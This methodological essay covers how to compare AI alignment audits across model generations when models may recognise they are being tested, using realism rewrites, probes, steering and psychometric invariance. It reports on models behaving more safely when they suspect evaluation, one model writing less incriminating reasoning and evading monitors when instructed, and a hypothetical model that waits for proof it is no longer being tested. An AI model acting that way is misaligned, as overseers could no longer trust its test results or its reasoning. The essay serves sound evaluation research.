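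If both models answer every question correctly, misreading is an unlikely cause of the shift. But a model can understand a story without believing it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that asking a model about its belief is less informative, because the answer doesn't show what the model recognised before anyone asked. They cite UK AI Security Institute figures showing that, when asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned a test spontaneously in only 2.3% of cases, against 11.0% for Opus 4.5. It may have recognised more tests without mentioning them, or it may only have become better at recognising them in hindsight.

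Anthropic said Opus 4.6's overall rate of misaligned behaviour was about as low as Opus 4.5's. An unchanged rate needs the same scrutiny as a falling one, because a model that has become better at recognising tests could also have become less aligned without its measured rate rising.

### Making the scenario more realistic

A paired rewrite makes a scenario more believable without changing the temptation. In the blackmail item, the auditor might add ordinary correspondence to a suspiciously tidy inbox and correct inconsistent dates, while keeping the secret, the threat of replacement and the means of sending the email the same. In the sycophancy item, the proud author could send the same proof in the middle of a long working conversation.

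Here is an invented experiment with 400 runs in each of four cells:

| Misbehaviour rate | Original version | Realistic version | Effect of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 18% | 20% | +2 points |
| Newer model | 4% | 15% | +11 points |
| Apparent improvement | 14 points | 5 points | |

An auditor with only the original version would report a fall of 14 percentage points. With the realistic version, the fall shrinks to 5. The rewrite raised the newer model's rate by 9 points more than the older model's, and this difference is the *interaction* between version and generation. If all runs are independent, its standard error is

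√((0.18×0.82 + 0.20×0.80 + 0.04×0.96 + 0.15×0.85) / 400) ≈ 0.034,

which gives a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 16 points. The rewrite therefore probably does affect the newer model more. How much improvement remains is less certain, because the interval for the 5 points runs from just below 0 to about 10.

On the log-odds scale, which suits rates near zero better, the rewrite raises misbehaviour by 0.13 for the older model and 1.44 for the newer one. A rise of 0.13 would have only taken the newer model from 4% to 4.5%, so the choice of scale doesn't explain the interaction.

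The interval of 2 to 16 is too narrow if the runs come from only a handful of scenarios, because some rewrites will change behaviour more than others and repeated runs of one scenario share its peculiarities. Suppose the interaction varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 10 points. If each cell contains ten scenarios with 40 runs each, the standard error is √(0.034² + 0.10²/10), or about 0.047, and the interval widens to about 0 to 18. With four scenarios it runs from −3 to 21. Even an unlimited number of runs would leave a margin of about 6 points with ten scenarios. Spreading the same 400 runs over forty scenarios brings the interval almost back to 2 to 16.

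In practice, it is hard to change realism alone. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) compares a basic automated audit with a more realistic one that starts from the same instructions. The researchers read the pairs of transcripts in which misbehaviour rose most for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. In the basic audits, the auditor typically announced the harmful purpose and the model refused, whereas the realistic audits presented the harmful part as routine professional work. In one case, a model preparing documents for a lawsuit objected, a partner in the firm dismissed the objection, and the model went on to use grounds that its own memo had called legally unsound.

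The realistic version may well resemble how harmful requests arrive in real offices, but it also made the harm less conspicuous and replaced an open demand with gentle pressure from a colleague. The model might have behaved the same way even if it had been certain it was being tested. Each generation also has to be tested on both versions, because a newer model that is better at spotting hidden harm could look safer on the realistic version for that reason alone.

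Extra detail may not make a scenario more convincing. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that open-weight models' evaluation awareness in agentic misalignment scenarios depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the surroundings were. Adding fifty emails to the inbox may therefore do nothing to reduce awareness, and making the task more plausible is likely to change the temptation to misbehave as well. The paper also found that removing metacognitive instructions from the system prompt eliminated awareness even in capable models. Where a scenario contains such instructions, an auditor can remove them without changing the story.

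Before interpreting the four cells, the auditor should check that the rewrite worked. Five people rated each of Petrova and Burden's scenarios, and the average scores were 4.10 out of 5 for overall realism and 3.86 for plausibility. Plausibility was lower partly because the scenarios included deliberate attacks on the model. But people may miss cues that models pick up. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) instead has a judge compare an audit transcript with a genuine one and choose the more realistic. A third of the 30 genuine sessions contain misbehaviour, so the judge can't identify the audit by misconduct alone. The researchers also scan every transcript for statements that the model suspects a test, with a separate code for when it is unsure. An auditor could run both checks on the original and the rewrite, separately for each generation.

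### Labels in place of rewrites

Adding a line that tells the model it is or isn't being tested is much easier than rewriting a scenario. *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026), a draft technical report, describes an experiment with 32,170 runs that tested such a line. The line told the model that it was being evaluated, that safety researchers would review its response, and that they would compare the response with its behaviour in deployment.

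The line had opposite effects on two models. On safety questions where the model did not mention a test under either version of the prompt, Qwen3-235B refused 22 points more often with the line and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 34 points less often. On another set of alignment prompts, with all responses included, the shifts were +5.4 points for Qwen3-235B and −6.7 points for Opus 4.7. Four other models showed no clear change on those prompts. In a separate phase, the same line left Opus 4.7's refusals unchanged on 125 safety questions, with an interval of −10 to +13 points. This result is hard to reconcile with the 34-point fall unless the model ran in a different configuration.

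Jonnalagadda suggests that Opus may have taken the mention of deployment as a hint to answer as it normally would. When he tested the three claims separately, none had a detectable effect. The line therefore mixes several cues, and a difference between generations could mean that they interpret the mixture differently.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* provides another reason for caution about labels. In one of its eight experiments, which span seven families of open-weight models, 35 models received harmful requests with various framings. Telling them that the situation was real lowered average compliance by 5.8 points, and telling them that a grader would assess the response lowered it by 4.8. If the labels had only changed whether the models believed they were being tested, the two should have had opposite effects. Perhaps any explicit remark about stakes makes these models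 more careful. Framing a request as hypothetical raised compliance in some models, including by 30 points in Qwen2-7B.

Comparing existing test prompts with prompts from real users avoids labels, but the prompts are no longer paired. Jonnalagadda gave six models 100 prompts of each kind, which Apollo Research had already sorted. All six refused the evaluation prompts more often, by 7.5 to 13.0 points, and five of the differences were significant after correction for multiple tests. The prompts also differ in topic and format. A corpus of evaluations presumably contains more requests that a model ought to refuse, so the gap is poor evidence that recognising a test causes refusals. Jonnalagadda calls it a predictive association.

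### Neutral rewrites as controls

Rewording a scenario can by itself change how a model behaves. A neutral rewrite, which rephrases the scenario without making it more or less realistic, measures that effect. Suppose a neutral rewrite raises the newer model's misbehaviour in the invented experiment from 4% to 9%. Then realism can explain only 6 of the 11 points that the realistic version added. If the neutral rewrite leaves the older model at 18%, the interaction attributable to realism drops from 9 points to 4.

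Models could plausibly react to rewording alone. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* describes an experiment in which models had to tell whether developers were overseeing them. A judge model picked the best of three neutral paraphrases of each question. This was the mildest rewrite tested, yet it significantly reduced accuracy in 13 of 36 models and raised it in some others. One paraphrase is therefore not enough. With several for each scenario, the auditor can see whether the result for the realistic version falls outside the normal range of results for the paraphrases.

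The same researchers also ran harmless prompts that were identical character for character, to measure how much the results vary when nothing changes. The average difference was 0.14 percentage points and the largest was 0.83, far below the framing effects. This control requires few resources and catches faults in the software and the judge.

The results also depended on the scoring method. Scoring with a keyword rule gave one significant framing effect among 140 combinations of model and framing, while scoring with a language model gave 21. In a further experiment, a small DeepSeek model received 2,587 harmful requests in both a real and a hypothetical form. Hard refusals fell from 16.5% in the real form to 10.7% in the hypothetical form, but compliance barely changed (11.2% and 11.4%). Nearly all the difference went into answers scored as ambiguous. An auditor would therefore report an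 effect of almost 6 points if they counted everything except refusal as misbehaviour, but almost no effect if they counted only compliance.

### Reading the model's reasoning

The model's written reasoning can suggest a cause that the existing rewrites weren't designed to test. It might show that the newer model treated the executive as the company's owner, or that it stopped treating the story as real at one email. The auditor can then test the explanation by rewriting that detail.

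Counting such remarks is error-prone. Jonnalagadda compared his judge's verdicts on 166 reasoning traces with human labels. With a broad definition of stated awareness, the judge found every case that people had marked, but about a fifth of its positive verdicts were wrong. With a strict definition, it was right 87% of the time but found only 38% of the cases. In 17% of the positive verdicts, the sentence that the judge quoted as evidence didn't appear in the reasoning, so it makes sense to search the trace for each quotation automatically and discard verdicts whose quotation is missing.

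Even a correctly identified remark about being tested may not explain the model's behaviour. In Jonnalagadda's first sample, the evaluation line increased Qwen3's refusals by 22 points more on questions where it also made the model start mentioning a test than on other questions. This suggested that the model refused because of the suspicion it had expressed. In a preregistered replication on new questions, the difference disappeared (−1.7 points, interval −17.5 to +13.9). Knecht and colleagues similarly found that models behave much the same whether or not they mention a test, with differences of at most 3.7 points for spontaneous mentions. But editing the models' reasoning did change covert misbehaviour in Hobbhahn's experiments, so whether such remarks explain behaviour probably depends on the behaviour and the model.

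With the latest models, it has also become harder to interpret the fact that a model doesn't mention tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra's *monitorability* is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour, here from the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Astra has more control over this reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model card describes the decrease in monitorability as substantial.

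These findings come mostly from adversarial tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, so they show what Astra can do when instructed, but not how it behaves in an ordinary audit. OpenAI considers Astra the better aligned of the two models. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the other model. If those flags depended partly on the model's reasoning, reduced monitorability could explain some of the drop. OpenAI concludes that alignment auditing needs methods beyond examining the chain of thought.

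For now, if a model explicitly says it suspects a test, that is good evidence that it does. In Jonnalagadda's validation, people agreed with 97% of the judge's labels of explicit evaluation recognition. The absence of such a statement is weak evidence that the model did not suspect a test, and probably weaker for Astra than for its predecessor.

If an item works differently in two closely related models, there are far fewer possible explanations than if it works differently in two ordinary generations. Bharadwaj, summarising work by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, notes that OLMo-3-32B-Think and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think share a base model and training data and differ only in some additional training. The study found that newer open-weight models mention evaluation more often and that this inflates their measured safety.

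### Probes of internal activations

Auditors with access to a model's activations can look for recognition that the model doesn't state, using probes that tell two kinds of prompt apart. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on rewritten prompts, even though one model's own accuracy on the rewrites fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. The model evidently still contained the information when its answers no longer reflected it. But rewrites preserve the subject of a prompt, so a probe that responds partly to subject matter would also stay accurate on them.

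Prompt format causes a similar problem for measurements based on the model's answers. The researchers used 5,733 prompts that combined each format (benchmark or casual) with each context (evaluation or deployment). The best AUROC on these prompts was 0.622, compared with 0.714 on ordinary transcripts. Gemma 2 9B had mostly learned what benchmarks look like, and its AUROC dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to guessing.

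The study bases its claim that awareness has several separate aspects on 15 correlations between six measures, but only one correlation was significant. Models that were better at identifying evaluation transcripts changed their behaviour less when a harmful request was reframed (ρ = −0.79). The strength of the internal signal was unrelated to how well a model identified evaluations. An auditor who corrects for one of these measures may therefore leave the others uncorrected.

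To validate a probe properly, researchers need to know whether the model recognised a particular prompt as a test, which they can't determine from the prompt's origin. Donnelly and colleagues therefore built a *model organism*, a model that researchers train to have a property they want to study. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add a section sign to their answers whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. Further training discouraged the model from discussing evaluations in its reasoning. The sign therefore labels recognition that the model doesn't put into words.

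How often the model added the sign depended strongly on context. When the system prompt only identified it as a member of the invented family, the model added the sign to 5.0% of its HarmBench answers. When the prompt also said that the model was being evaluated, the rate was 94.3%, and when the prompt said that it was not, the sign disappeared. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the model added the sign to 99.7% of its answers without being told of an evaluation.

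Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from the activations, using methods they had built on the original model so that the methods would not depend on the sign's new meaning. They tested ten probes, a "Jacobian Lens" that translates activations into related words, and "activation oracles", which are copies of the model trained to answer questions about activations. Across four datasets, the median AUROC was 0.661 for the best probe, 0.717 for the best version of the lens and 0.632 for the best oracle. These figures are somewhat inflated because the best versions were chosen after testing. On a set of harmful requests written to arouse suspicion, all three methods performed close to chance.

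The probes that scored much higher, at 0.98, had a different and easier task. They only had to separate prompts written as evaluations from prompts written as ordinary use. Auditors need to know what the model recognised in a given run, and current methods are not reliable enough for that.

The organism is also a poor substitute for the blackmail item. It reacts mainly to exam-like questions, and in agentic misalignment scenarios it produced the sign in only 0.4% of runs, even when told in the prompt that it was being evaluated. Donnelly and colleagues attribute this to the unfamiliar format of those tasks. Researchers can't use the organism to validate a detector for staged companies until it labels them correctly.

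### Steering towards or away from awareness

Steering changes the model instead of the item. Researchers find a direction in the model's activations associated with test awareness, strengthen or weaken it, and run the same scenario again. This leaves the temptation and the wording unchanged, but it requires access to the model's internals and a lot of work.

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, manipulated test awareness in three open-weight models of 32 billion parameters. They collected passages of reasoning in which the models did or didn't suspect a test, and trained a probe to distinguish them with 93–95% accuracy. They then altered the 800 rows of each model's weights most closely aligned with the probe's direction. In QwQ-32B, the rate of stated test awareness fell from 17.7% to 0.8% when they steered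 in one direction and rose to 57.9% when they steered in the other.

To see the effect on behaviour, they wrote 150 harmful tasks, such as forging an academic transcript, and gave each one a real and an obviously fictional target. The models carried out the tasks with real targets at these rates:

| Model | No steering | Towards unawareness | Towards awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
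| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

Suppressing test awareness doubled the rate at which Qwen3 carried out the task, so awareness had apparently been lowering it. Suppression lowered QwQ's rate, perhaps because QwQ is more willing to help with a forgery when it treats the request as an exercise. Without steering, QwQ completed 69.7% of the tasks with fictional targets, almost twice its rate for real ones. An auditor who assumes that test awareness always makes a model look safer would therefore correct QwQ's rate in the wrong direction. The rates are approximate because Abdelnabi and Salem counted any non-empty tool call as carrying out the task.

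Steering can also disturb a model in ways unrelated to awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* controls for this by steering equally hard in random directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering along the awareness direction at three layers changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 points, and random directions had no such effect. The model became safer when steered towards deployment and less safe when steered towards evaluation, as QwQ had. Steering at a single layer had only marginal effects in the three other models tested, so a null result may just mean that the intervention was too weak.

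Comparing generations is harder because an intervention of the same numerical strength may remove most of the awareness in one model and little in another. The auditor could adjust the strength until stated awareness falls by the same amount in both, but this again relies on the models stating their awareness. It is safer to test a range of strengths in each model and report the results at every strength, along with a check that ordinary capabilities remain intact.

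Hobbhahn describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had become more prominent during alignment training. Many of these features were associated with fake or suspicious content. Suppressing some of them reduced the model's stated awareness of being tested and increased its misaligned behaviour, which moved its results towards those of its predecessor, Sonnet 4. Part of the measured improvement between the two generations therefore seems to have depended on such features.

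The effect was smaller in Opus 4.6. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that inhibiting awareness led to "modest increases" in some misaligned behaviour, particularly misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts, with limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic offers two interpretations. The model may be more willing to assist with misuse in real deployment than the audit suggested. Alternatively, wondering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also wonder this in deployment and the audit result would stand.

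Zvi thinks this should not be hard to test, and combining steering with paired rewrites could do it. The auditor would suppress the model's awareness of being tested in both the staged version of a misuse request and a version built from ordinary work that the model rarely suspects. If suspicion lowers the misuse rate only because the scenario looks staged, suppression should increase misuse on the staged version and leave the ordinary one almost unchanged. If suspicion is part of how the model recognises misuse, the rate should rise on both.

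## Deciding what may be claimed when items are not invariant

After flagging some items and looking for the cause, the auditor has to decide what to do with them and what to tell readers. An invented suite of ten items shows how much this decision can affect the reported result. In the older generation, every item has a misbehaviour rate of 20%. In the newer generation, the six items that passed every check have a rate of 13%, and the four flagged items have a rate of 0.5%. The average for the newer generation is (6 × 13% + 4 × 0.5%)/10 = 8%.

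Misbehaviour fell by 12 percentage points on the full suite and by 7 on the six sound items. The 5-point difference arises because misbehaviour fell by 12.5 points more on the flagged items, which make up 40% of the suite, than on the sound ones.

### Five ways to treat a flagged item

The auditor can keep the item and report its effect. This discards no data, and the 12-point fall did happen on these ten items. But the size of the fall depends on the mix of items. With two flagged items out of ten, it would have been 9.5 points, and with six, 14.5. *Within-Trait Heterogeneity in Age Group Differences in Personality Domains and Facets* describes the same problem in people. When aspects of a personality trait change differently with age, a researcher's conclusion about the trait depends on which aspects the questionnaire covers.

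Another option is to keep the item in the factor model but estimate a separate threshold for it in each generation, and a separate loading if necessary. Byrne, Shavelson and Muthén introduced this approach, called *partial invariance*, in 1989. Only the six sound items then determine the average difference between generations, while the flagged items can still help to rank models within a generation. This works well when most items in the suite are sound and the cause of the shift is unknown. With three or more generations, however, each comparison may use different items. If the second generation improved by 7 points on one set of items and the third by 5 points on another, the auditor can't add these up and claim a 12-point improvement.

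Dropping a non-invariant item makes sense if the item has a fault unrelated to the construct, such as an outdated date that only newer models detect. Otherwise, dropping it can remove the behaviour that changed from the comparison, such as blackmail if the developer trained newer models against it.

Dropping items can also hide worsening behavior. Suppose the rates on nine items fall from 20% to 13% while the rate on the tenth rises to 60%, because newer models can complete a fraud that older ones usually bungled. The full suite shows a rate of 17.7%. Dropping the flagged tenth item lowers the rate to 13% and leaves the most important safety result out of the report.

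Before removing a statistically flagged item, the auditor therefore needs evidence from outside the test, such as a realism experiment, that the cause of the flag is irrelevant to the construct. If the cause remains unknown, the report should give the results with and without the item.

A replacement item is useful when newer models recognise the old one or almost never fail it. The auditor should also run the replacement on older models and check that it measures the same construct. A change of format alone can make the two items measure different things. Didenko and colleagues cite STONIC, another study of models' values, in which the same model's questionnaire answers and free-text responses to situations had a median rank correlation of only about 0.04.

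Finally, the auditor can give up the comparison, which is the right choice if the items group differently in the two generations or if there are no credible anchors. STONIC set conditions for combining results from different formats, found that its data did not meet them, and published a separate profile for each format. An auditor can likewise publish a separate profile for each generation. The newer model's results on each item are still useful to anyone deciding how to deploy it.

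### Reporting both figures

For the ten-item suite, a short statement could cover everything a reader needs:

> Misbehaviour fell from 20% to 8% across all ten items. It fell from 20% to 13% on the six items that showed no sign of working differently, and from 20% to 0.5% on the four flagged items. The cause of the larger fall is unknown. A shift common to all ten items could explain some or all of the improvement.

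With 200 independent runs per item in each generation, the 95% margin of error is about 2 points for the 12-point fall and 3 points for the 7-point fall. The 12-point figure deserves less trust, but its interval is narrower because it uses more runs.

These margins ignore the choice of items. The psychometricians Robitzsch and Lüdtke suggest treating differences between items as another source of uncertainty, as some international school assessments do. In this suite, the falls on single items have a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, so the standard error of their average is 6.5/√10, or about 2 points. The interval for the 12-point fall then runs from roughly 7 to 17 points. This is probably still too narrow, because the calculation treats the items as independent, but the four flagged items may well have shifted for the same reason.

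The 7-point fall, about 0.5 on the log-odds scale, doesn't prove a change in disposition either, because the responses can't show whether θ rose or all six items became easier.

A moderate rise in evaluation awareness could account for the whole fall without any change in disposition. Suppose both generations misbehave in 22% of runs when they don't recognise a test and in 2% when they do. If older models recognise the six items as tests in 10% of runs, they misbehave in 20% of runs overall. If newer models recognise them in 45% of runs, they misbehave in 13% overall.

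### When a behaviour takes a new form

Replacing an item is especially hard when stronger models express the same construct in a different way. Developmental psychologists call this *heterotypic continuity*, which Petersen, Choe and LeBeau's *Studying a moving target in development* (2020) describes as a change with age in a construct's behavioural signs but not its meaning. For example, externalizing problems include antagonism and poor self-restraint, which may lead a small child to bite and a teenager to break rules or take drugs. Someone who counted only bites would conclude that nearly all children grow out of externalizing problems.

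Sycophancy could change in a similar way. In an invented example, an older model praises bad work in 20% of runs and its successor in 5%. On a new item, which tests whether the model leaves out the main fault, the older model fails in 3% of runs and the newer one in 15%. The older model rarely notices the fault, so it rarely has the chance to withhold it. Sycophancy falls by 15 points on the old item and rises by 12 on the new one. An auditor who replaced the old item and compared 20% with 15% would report a fall of 5 points, which measures nothing because the two figures come from different items.

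Petersen, Demko and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Development of Psychopathology Using Changing Measures to Account for Heterotypic Continuity*, compared several ways of handling such changes. They followed 231 children between the ages of 3 and 7.5, using parent and teacher questionnaires. Parents also answered externalizing questions meant for the other age group, so the researchers could score the same children in different ways. They then checked which scores best matched their laboratory observations of the children's compliance and attention. Both should be lower in children with higher problem scores, so a more negative correlation indicates a better match.

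| Scoring of externalizing problems | Correlation with compliance | Correlation with attention |
|---|---|---|
| Every item at every age | −.09 | −.12 |
| Only items valid at all ages | −.15 | −.16 |
| Items valid at each age, averaged | −.22 | −.24 |
| Items valid at each age, linked to one scale | −.25 | −.28 |

The last method uses the items shared by both age groups as anchors to place the rest on the same scale. The results support changing the items with age, but the best score still accounts for less than 8% of the variation in attention. Most of the gain came from choosing suitable items. Linking improved on simple averaging by only 0.03 to 0.04, and the difference was not significant for compliance. Petersen and colleagues report that the traditional methods often misclassified whether a child's problems persisted, but they used their own linked scores as the standard, so this is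 not independent evidence for linking.

The method depends on the quality of its anchors. The parent questionnaires for younger and older children have 24 and 35 externalizing items, respectively, and share 7. They share only one item for thought-disordered problems, so any shift in that item would move the whole scale. *Methodological and Statistical Considerations for the National Children's Study* calls for evidence both that different items at different ages measure the same construct and that their scores are on the same scale.

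*Measuring the development of inhibitory control*, a review of 198 studies by Petersen, Hoyniak and colleagues, found that tasks were useful for less than three years of childhood on average, because younger children failed nearly everything or older ones passed nearly everything. The review concludes that invariance over time is neither sufficient nor necessary for studying development, and that theory and construct validity should guide the choice of measures. *Creating a Developmental Scale to Account for Heterotypic Continuity in Development*, by Petersen, LeBeau and Choe, reports simulations in which growth estimates were less accurate when researchers ignored heterotypic continuity, the persistence of a construct in a new form. Unlike a researcher running a simulation, an auditor has to establish that the construct has persisted.

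One behaviour can predict another without sharing its cause, so prediction alone does not show that both express the same tendency. *Heterotypic and homotypic continuity in psychopathology* uses the term "heterotypic continuity" when one disorder predicts a different one later in life. AI developers whose older models flattered most might now have the models that leave out most criticism, only because those developers test less thoroughly. An experiment would be more convincing. If both behaviours become more common when the user is proud of the work, and both disappear when he asks for a harsh review, they probably express the same tendency to please.

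The precedent is also weaker for models than for children, because a psychologist can watch the same child stop biting and start breaking rules, while an older and a newer model are separate respondents. However, auditors have the advantage of still being able to give the new items to the older model.

### The dispute over whether invariance is necessary

Some researchers doubt that a comparison needs invariance at all. The best-known exchange concerns surveys of values in different countries. In *Non-invariance?* (2023), Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues argue that the arithmetic of scales with fixed end points is a main source of non-invariance. When a country's average is close to the end of a scale, its answers have little room to vary, so the items can't correlate as they do in a country near the middle. A failed invariance test then doesn't show that people understood the questions differently.

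Alignment audits have the same difficulty when a newer generation scores close to perfect, as Meredith's example of the S-shaped curve showed.

Welzel and colleagues add that non-invariance did not affect how their index of values related to other variables. They consider these relationships a better test of a measure than invariance.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that factor models for ordered categories can handle scales with end points. They also argue that relationships with other variables can serve as a test only if scores are already comparable. In *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* (2023), Fischer, Karl and colleagues add that scores can show the expected relationships and still be systematically biased. In an audit, adding ten points to every newer model's safety score would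 leave the score's correlations with other variables unchanged within that generation, but would make the whole generation look safer. The objection therefore seems decisive against using such correlations to support a claim about average progress.

In *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) responded with a mathematical proof and an example to support their claim that differences in averages produce non-invariance on such scales. The proof can establish that a failed test is inconclusive, but not that the scores are comparable.

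The disagreement is partly about what a score is. In a *reflective* measure, the trait causes the responses, as a fever causes a high thermometer reading. In a *formative* measure, the items define the quantity, as a basket of goods defines a price index. Meuleman and colleagues say that their opponents treat values as formative without enough theoretical justification. An auditor can choose either view but has to apply it consistently. The average over ten scenarios, which fell by 12 points, is a legitimate index of behaviour in those scenarios. An auditor who interprets the fall as a sign of a safer disposition has adopted the reflective view and needs invariance.

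Robitzsch and Lüdtke go further and deny that full, partial or approximate invariance is a precondition for meaningful comparison. A failure of invariance means that the difference between groups varies from item to item. Medical researchers report the average effect of a drug even when it helps some patients more than others, so Robitzsch and Lüdtke see no reason why a psychologist can't report an average difference. They add that if a questionnaire is fixed, it doesn't matter that a shorter version would give another result. Removing items may even reduce validity if the group differences on those items are relevant to the construct.

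Funder and Gardiner have also questioned the invariance requirement. Bratt cites them in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* and considers invariance valuable but not strictly necessary for all comparisons between countries. He studied social and political trust using answers from 546,954 people in 39 countries. Countries' simple average scores were practically indistinguishable from factor scores based on approximate invariance. The choice between those methods therefore seems to matter little, but both would contain any bias that affected all the items equally.

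### Approximate invariance and alignment optimisation

*Approximate invariance* allows small differences in item parameters between groups. One Bayesian version assumes in advance that these differences follow a narrow normal distribution around zero. All the items then contribute to the estimated group difference.

Another approach is *alignment optimisation*, in which the analyst estimates loadings and intercepts separately for each group, then looks for the group averages and spreads that minimise the total difference between item parameters. This total sums roughly the square root of each difference, so the solution tends to have a few large differences rather than many moderate ones.

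The choice of method matters for the ten-item suite. On the log-odds scale, the six sound items shifted by 0.5 and the four flagged items by 3.9. If every item has a discrimination of 1 and θ rose by 0.5, the remaining difference is zero for each sound item and 3.4 for each flagged one. The square roots of these differences add up to about 7.4. The total would be 12.7 if θ rose by 1.9, the average shift, and 11.1 if it rose by 3.9. Alignment optimisation therefore gives an estimate of 0.5. The Bayesian version would give one close to 1.9 if it weighted all the items equally.

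The same responses give two estimates of progress, one nearly four times the other. Robitzsch and Lüdtke argue that there is no statistical reason to prefer either, because each method assumes a different pattern of item shifts and a short scale can't show which pattern is correct. Alignment optimisation also depends on most items being sound. With six flagged items and four sound ones, it would have produced 3.9.

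Yang and Ma (2026) give a recent warning about the method in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*. They reanalysed a survey in which 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions answered 12 questions about how trustworthy scientists are. Scalar invariance did not hold, and the partial invariance model did not converge. Alignment optimisation gave an acceptable solution for only two of the four factors, benevolence and openness. Replacing the original scores with those aligned scores changed the rank of 62 of the 68 places, by a median of three positions, and removed a negative association between the scores and populist attitudes to science.

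Most of this change seems to come from losing two factors. When Yang and Ma compared unaligned and aligned scores on the same two factors, only 36 places changed rank, by a median of one position, and the association with populist attitudes did not differ significantly. An auditor who could align only some parts of a suite would be measuring a narrower construct, which is also the problem with dropping the flagged items.

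Alignment optimisation is also of little help with only two generations, because it is meant for many groups. An audit could create more groups by treating each developer's older and newer models separately, but each group would then contain only a handful of related models. That is too few for the method's first step, which requires separate estimates for each group.

### Which arguments apply to a release decision

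The argument about fixed questionnaires is limited because someone deciding whether to release a model needs to predict how it will behave in situations outside the suite. The 12-point fall accurately describes the ten scenarios, but if behavior in the flagged scenarios improved only because they look staged, little of that improvement will carry over to the situations users put the model in.

Kusano, Napier and Jost (2025), in *The Mismeasure of Culture*, trace the invariance requirement to concerns about fairness when institutions make high-stakes decisions about selecting individuals. They argue that its assumptions are usually irrelevant to comparisons between societies. Deciding whether to release a model is more like selecting an individual, because a company or regulator judges one particular model and a biased score can lead to a harmful decision. The concern, however, is public safety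 rather than fairness to the model.

For one model, even scalar invariance isn't enough to make equal scores mean the same thing. The best estimate of a respondent's true score lies between the observed score and the group average:

estimate = group average + reliability × (observed score − group average).

An older and a newer model that both behave safely in 90% of runs can receive different estimates when each score is adjusted toward its generation's average. If reliability is 0.8 and the generations average 80% and 92%, the estimates are 88% for the older model and 90.4% for the newer one. The gap shrinks as reliability rises. It differs from item bias because it arises even when every item works identically in both generations.

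The proposal to rely on relationships with other variables would be useful if auditors could compare test scores with harm in real use. They may have such data for older models but not for an unreleased model, though a limited release could provide some.

A release decision may not require a comparison between generations. If the rule is that a model must misbehave in fewer than 1% of realistic cases, its predecessor's score is irrelevant. The auditor then needs the items to work the same way in the test and in deployment, which is a different kind of invariance and just as hard to establish.

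### Hiding the test or making recognition harmless

To make test results carry over to deployment, auditors can try to prevent models from noticing tests, or developers can try to build models that behave the same when they do notice. *Eval-unawareness ≠ Eval-invariance*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues for the second aim, which it calls *evaluation invariance*. This property concerns one model in two situations, whereas measurement invariance concerns two groups of models with the same trait.

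The post argues that realistic tests will soon be outdated and that models can already tell when someone has tampered with their reasoning. Its author also finds it hard to imagine that a superintelligent model able to automate science couldn't recognise an evaluation. If a model behaved the same way whether or not it was being evaluated, its awareness of evaluations would no longer matter to the auditor.

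One commenter on the post is more optimistic about keeping models unaware that they are being tested. A dangerous model would have goals that conflict with human goals, and a bad test result could lead developers to retrain it, so it would have a reason to behave differently in tests. Removing that reason may require solving most of the alignment problem first. The commenter sees a lot of room to make tests more realistic, for example by giving a new model prompts from real use, including those that led earlier models to misbehave. This wouldn't work forever, because a sufficiently intelligent model could wait for evidence that it is no longer in a test, such as the solution to a famous unsolved factoring problem.

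Invariant behaviour looks like the better long-term aim, but to verify it, auditors still have to observe the model when it doesn't suspect a test, either by using realistic tasks or by steering its activations. Training a model to ignore an explicit label might not teach it to ignore other signs of a test.

Invariant behaviour can also be unsafe. In peralice's experiment, telling the models they were in a benchmark hardly changed Claude Fable 5.1's cheating rate but greatly reduced Fable 5.2's. The older version was more invariant by this measure, but it cheated more often in both conditions.

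Knowing that test recognition has a small effect would be enough to compare generations. If recognising a test lowers each generation's misbehaviour by between 0 and 2 points, differences in awareness can explain at most 2 points of the 7-point fall, however often either generation recognises the test. Auditors can therefore put a limit on the bias without knowing exactly what a model recognised in each run.

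### Matching claims to evidence

Each row of the table assumes the auditor also has the evidence in the rows above it. The figures come from the ten-item suite. For alignment items, nobody seems to have published the evidence that the last two rows require.

| Evidence obtained | Strongest permissible claim |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one model, with a validated judge | This model misbehaved in 8% of runs on these items. |
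| An older model run on the same items in the same configuration, with judge errors checked for both | The newer model misbehaved 12 points less often than the older one on these items. |
| Several models per generation from the same developers, with uncertainty calculated across models | These developers' newer models misbehave less often on these items, on average. |
| DIF tests with enough power to find large shifts | The fall is 12 points on all the items and 7 on those with no detected relative shift. |
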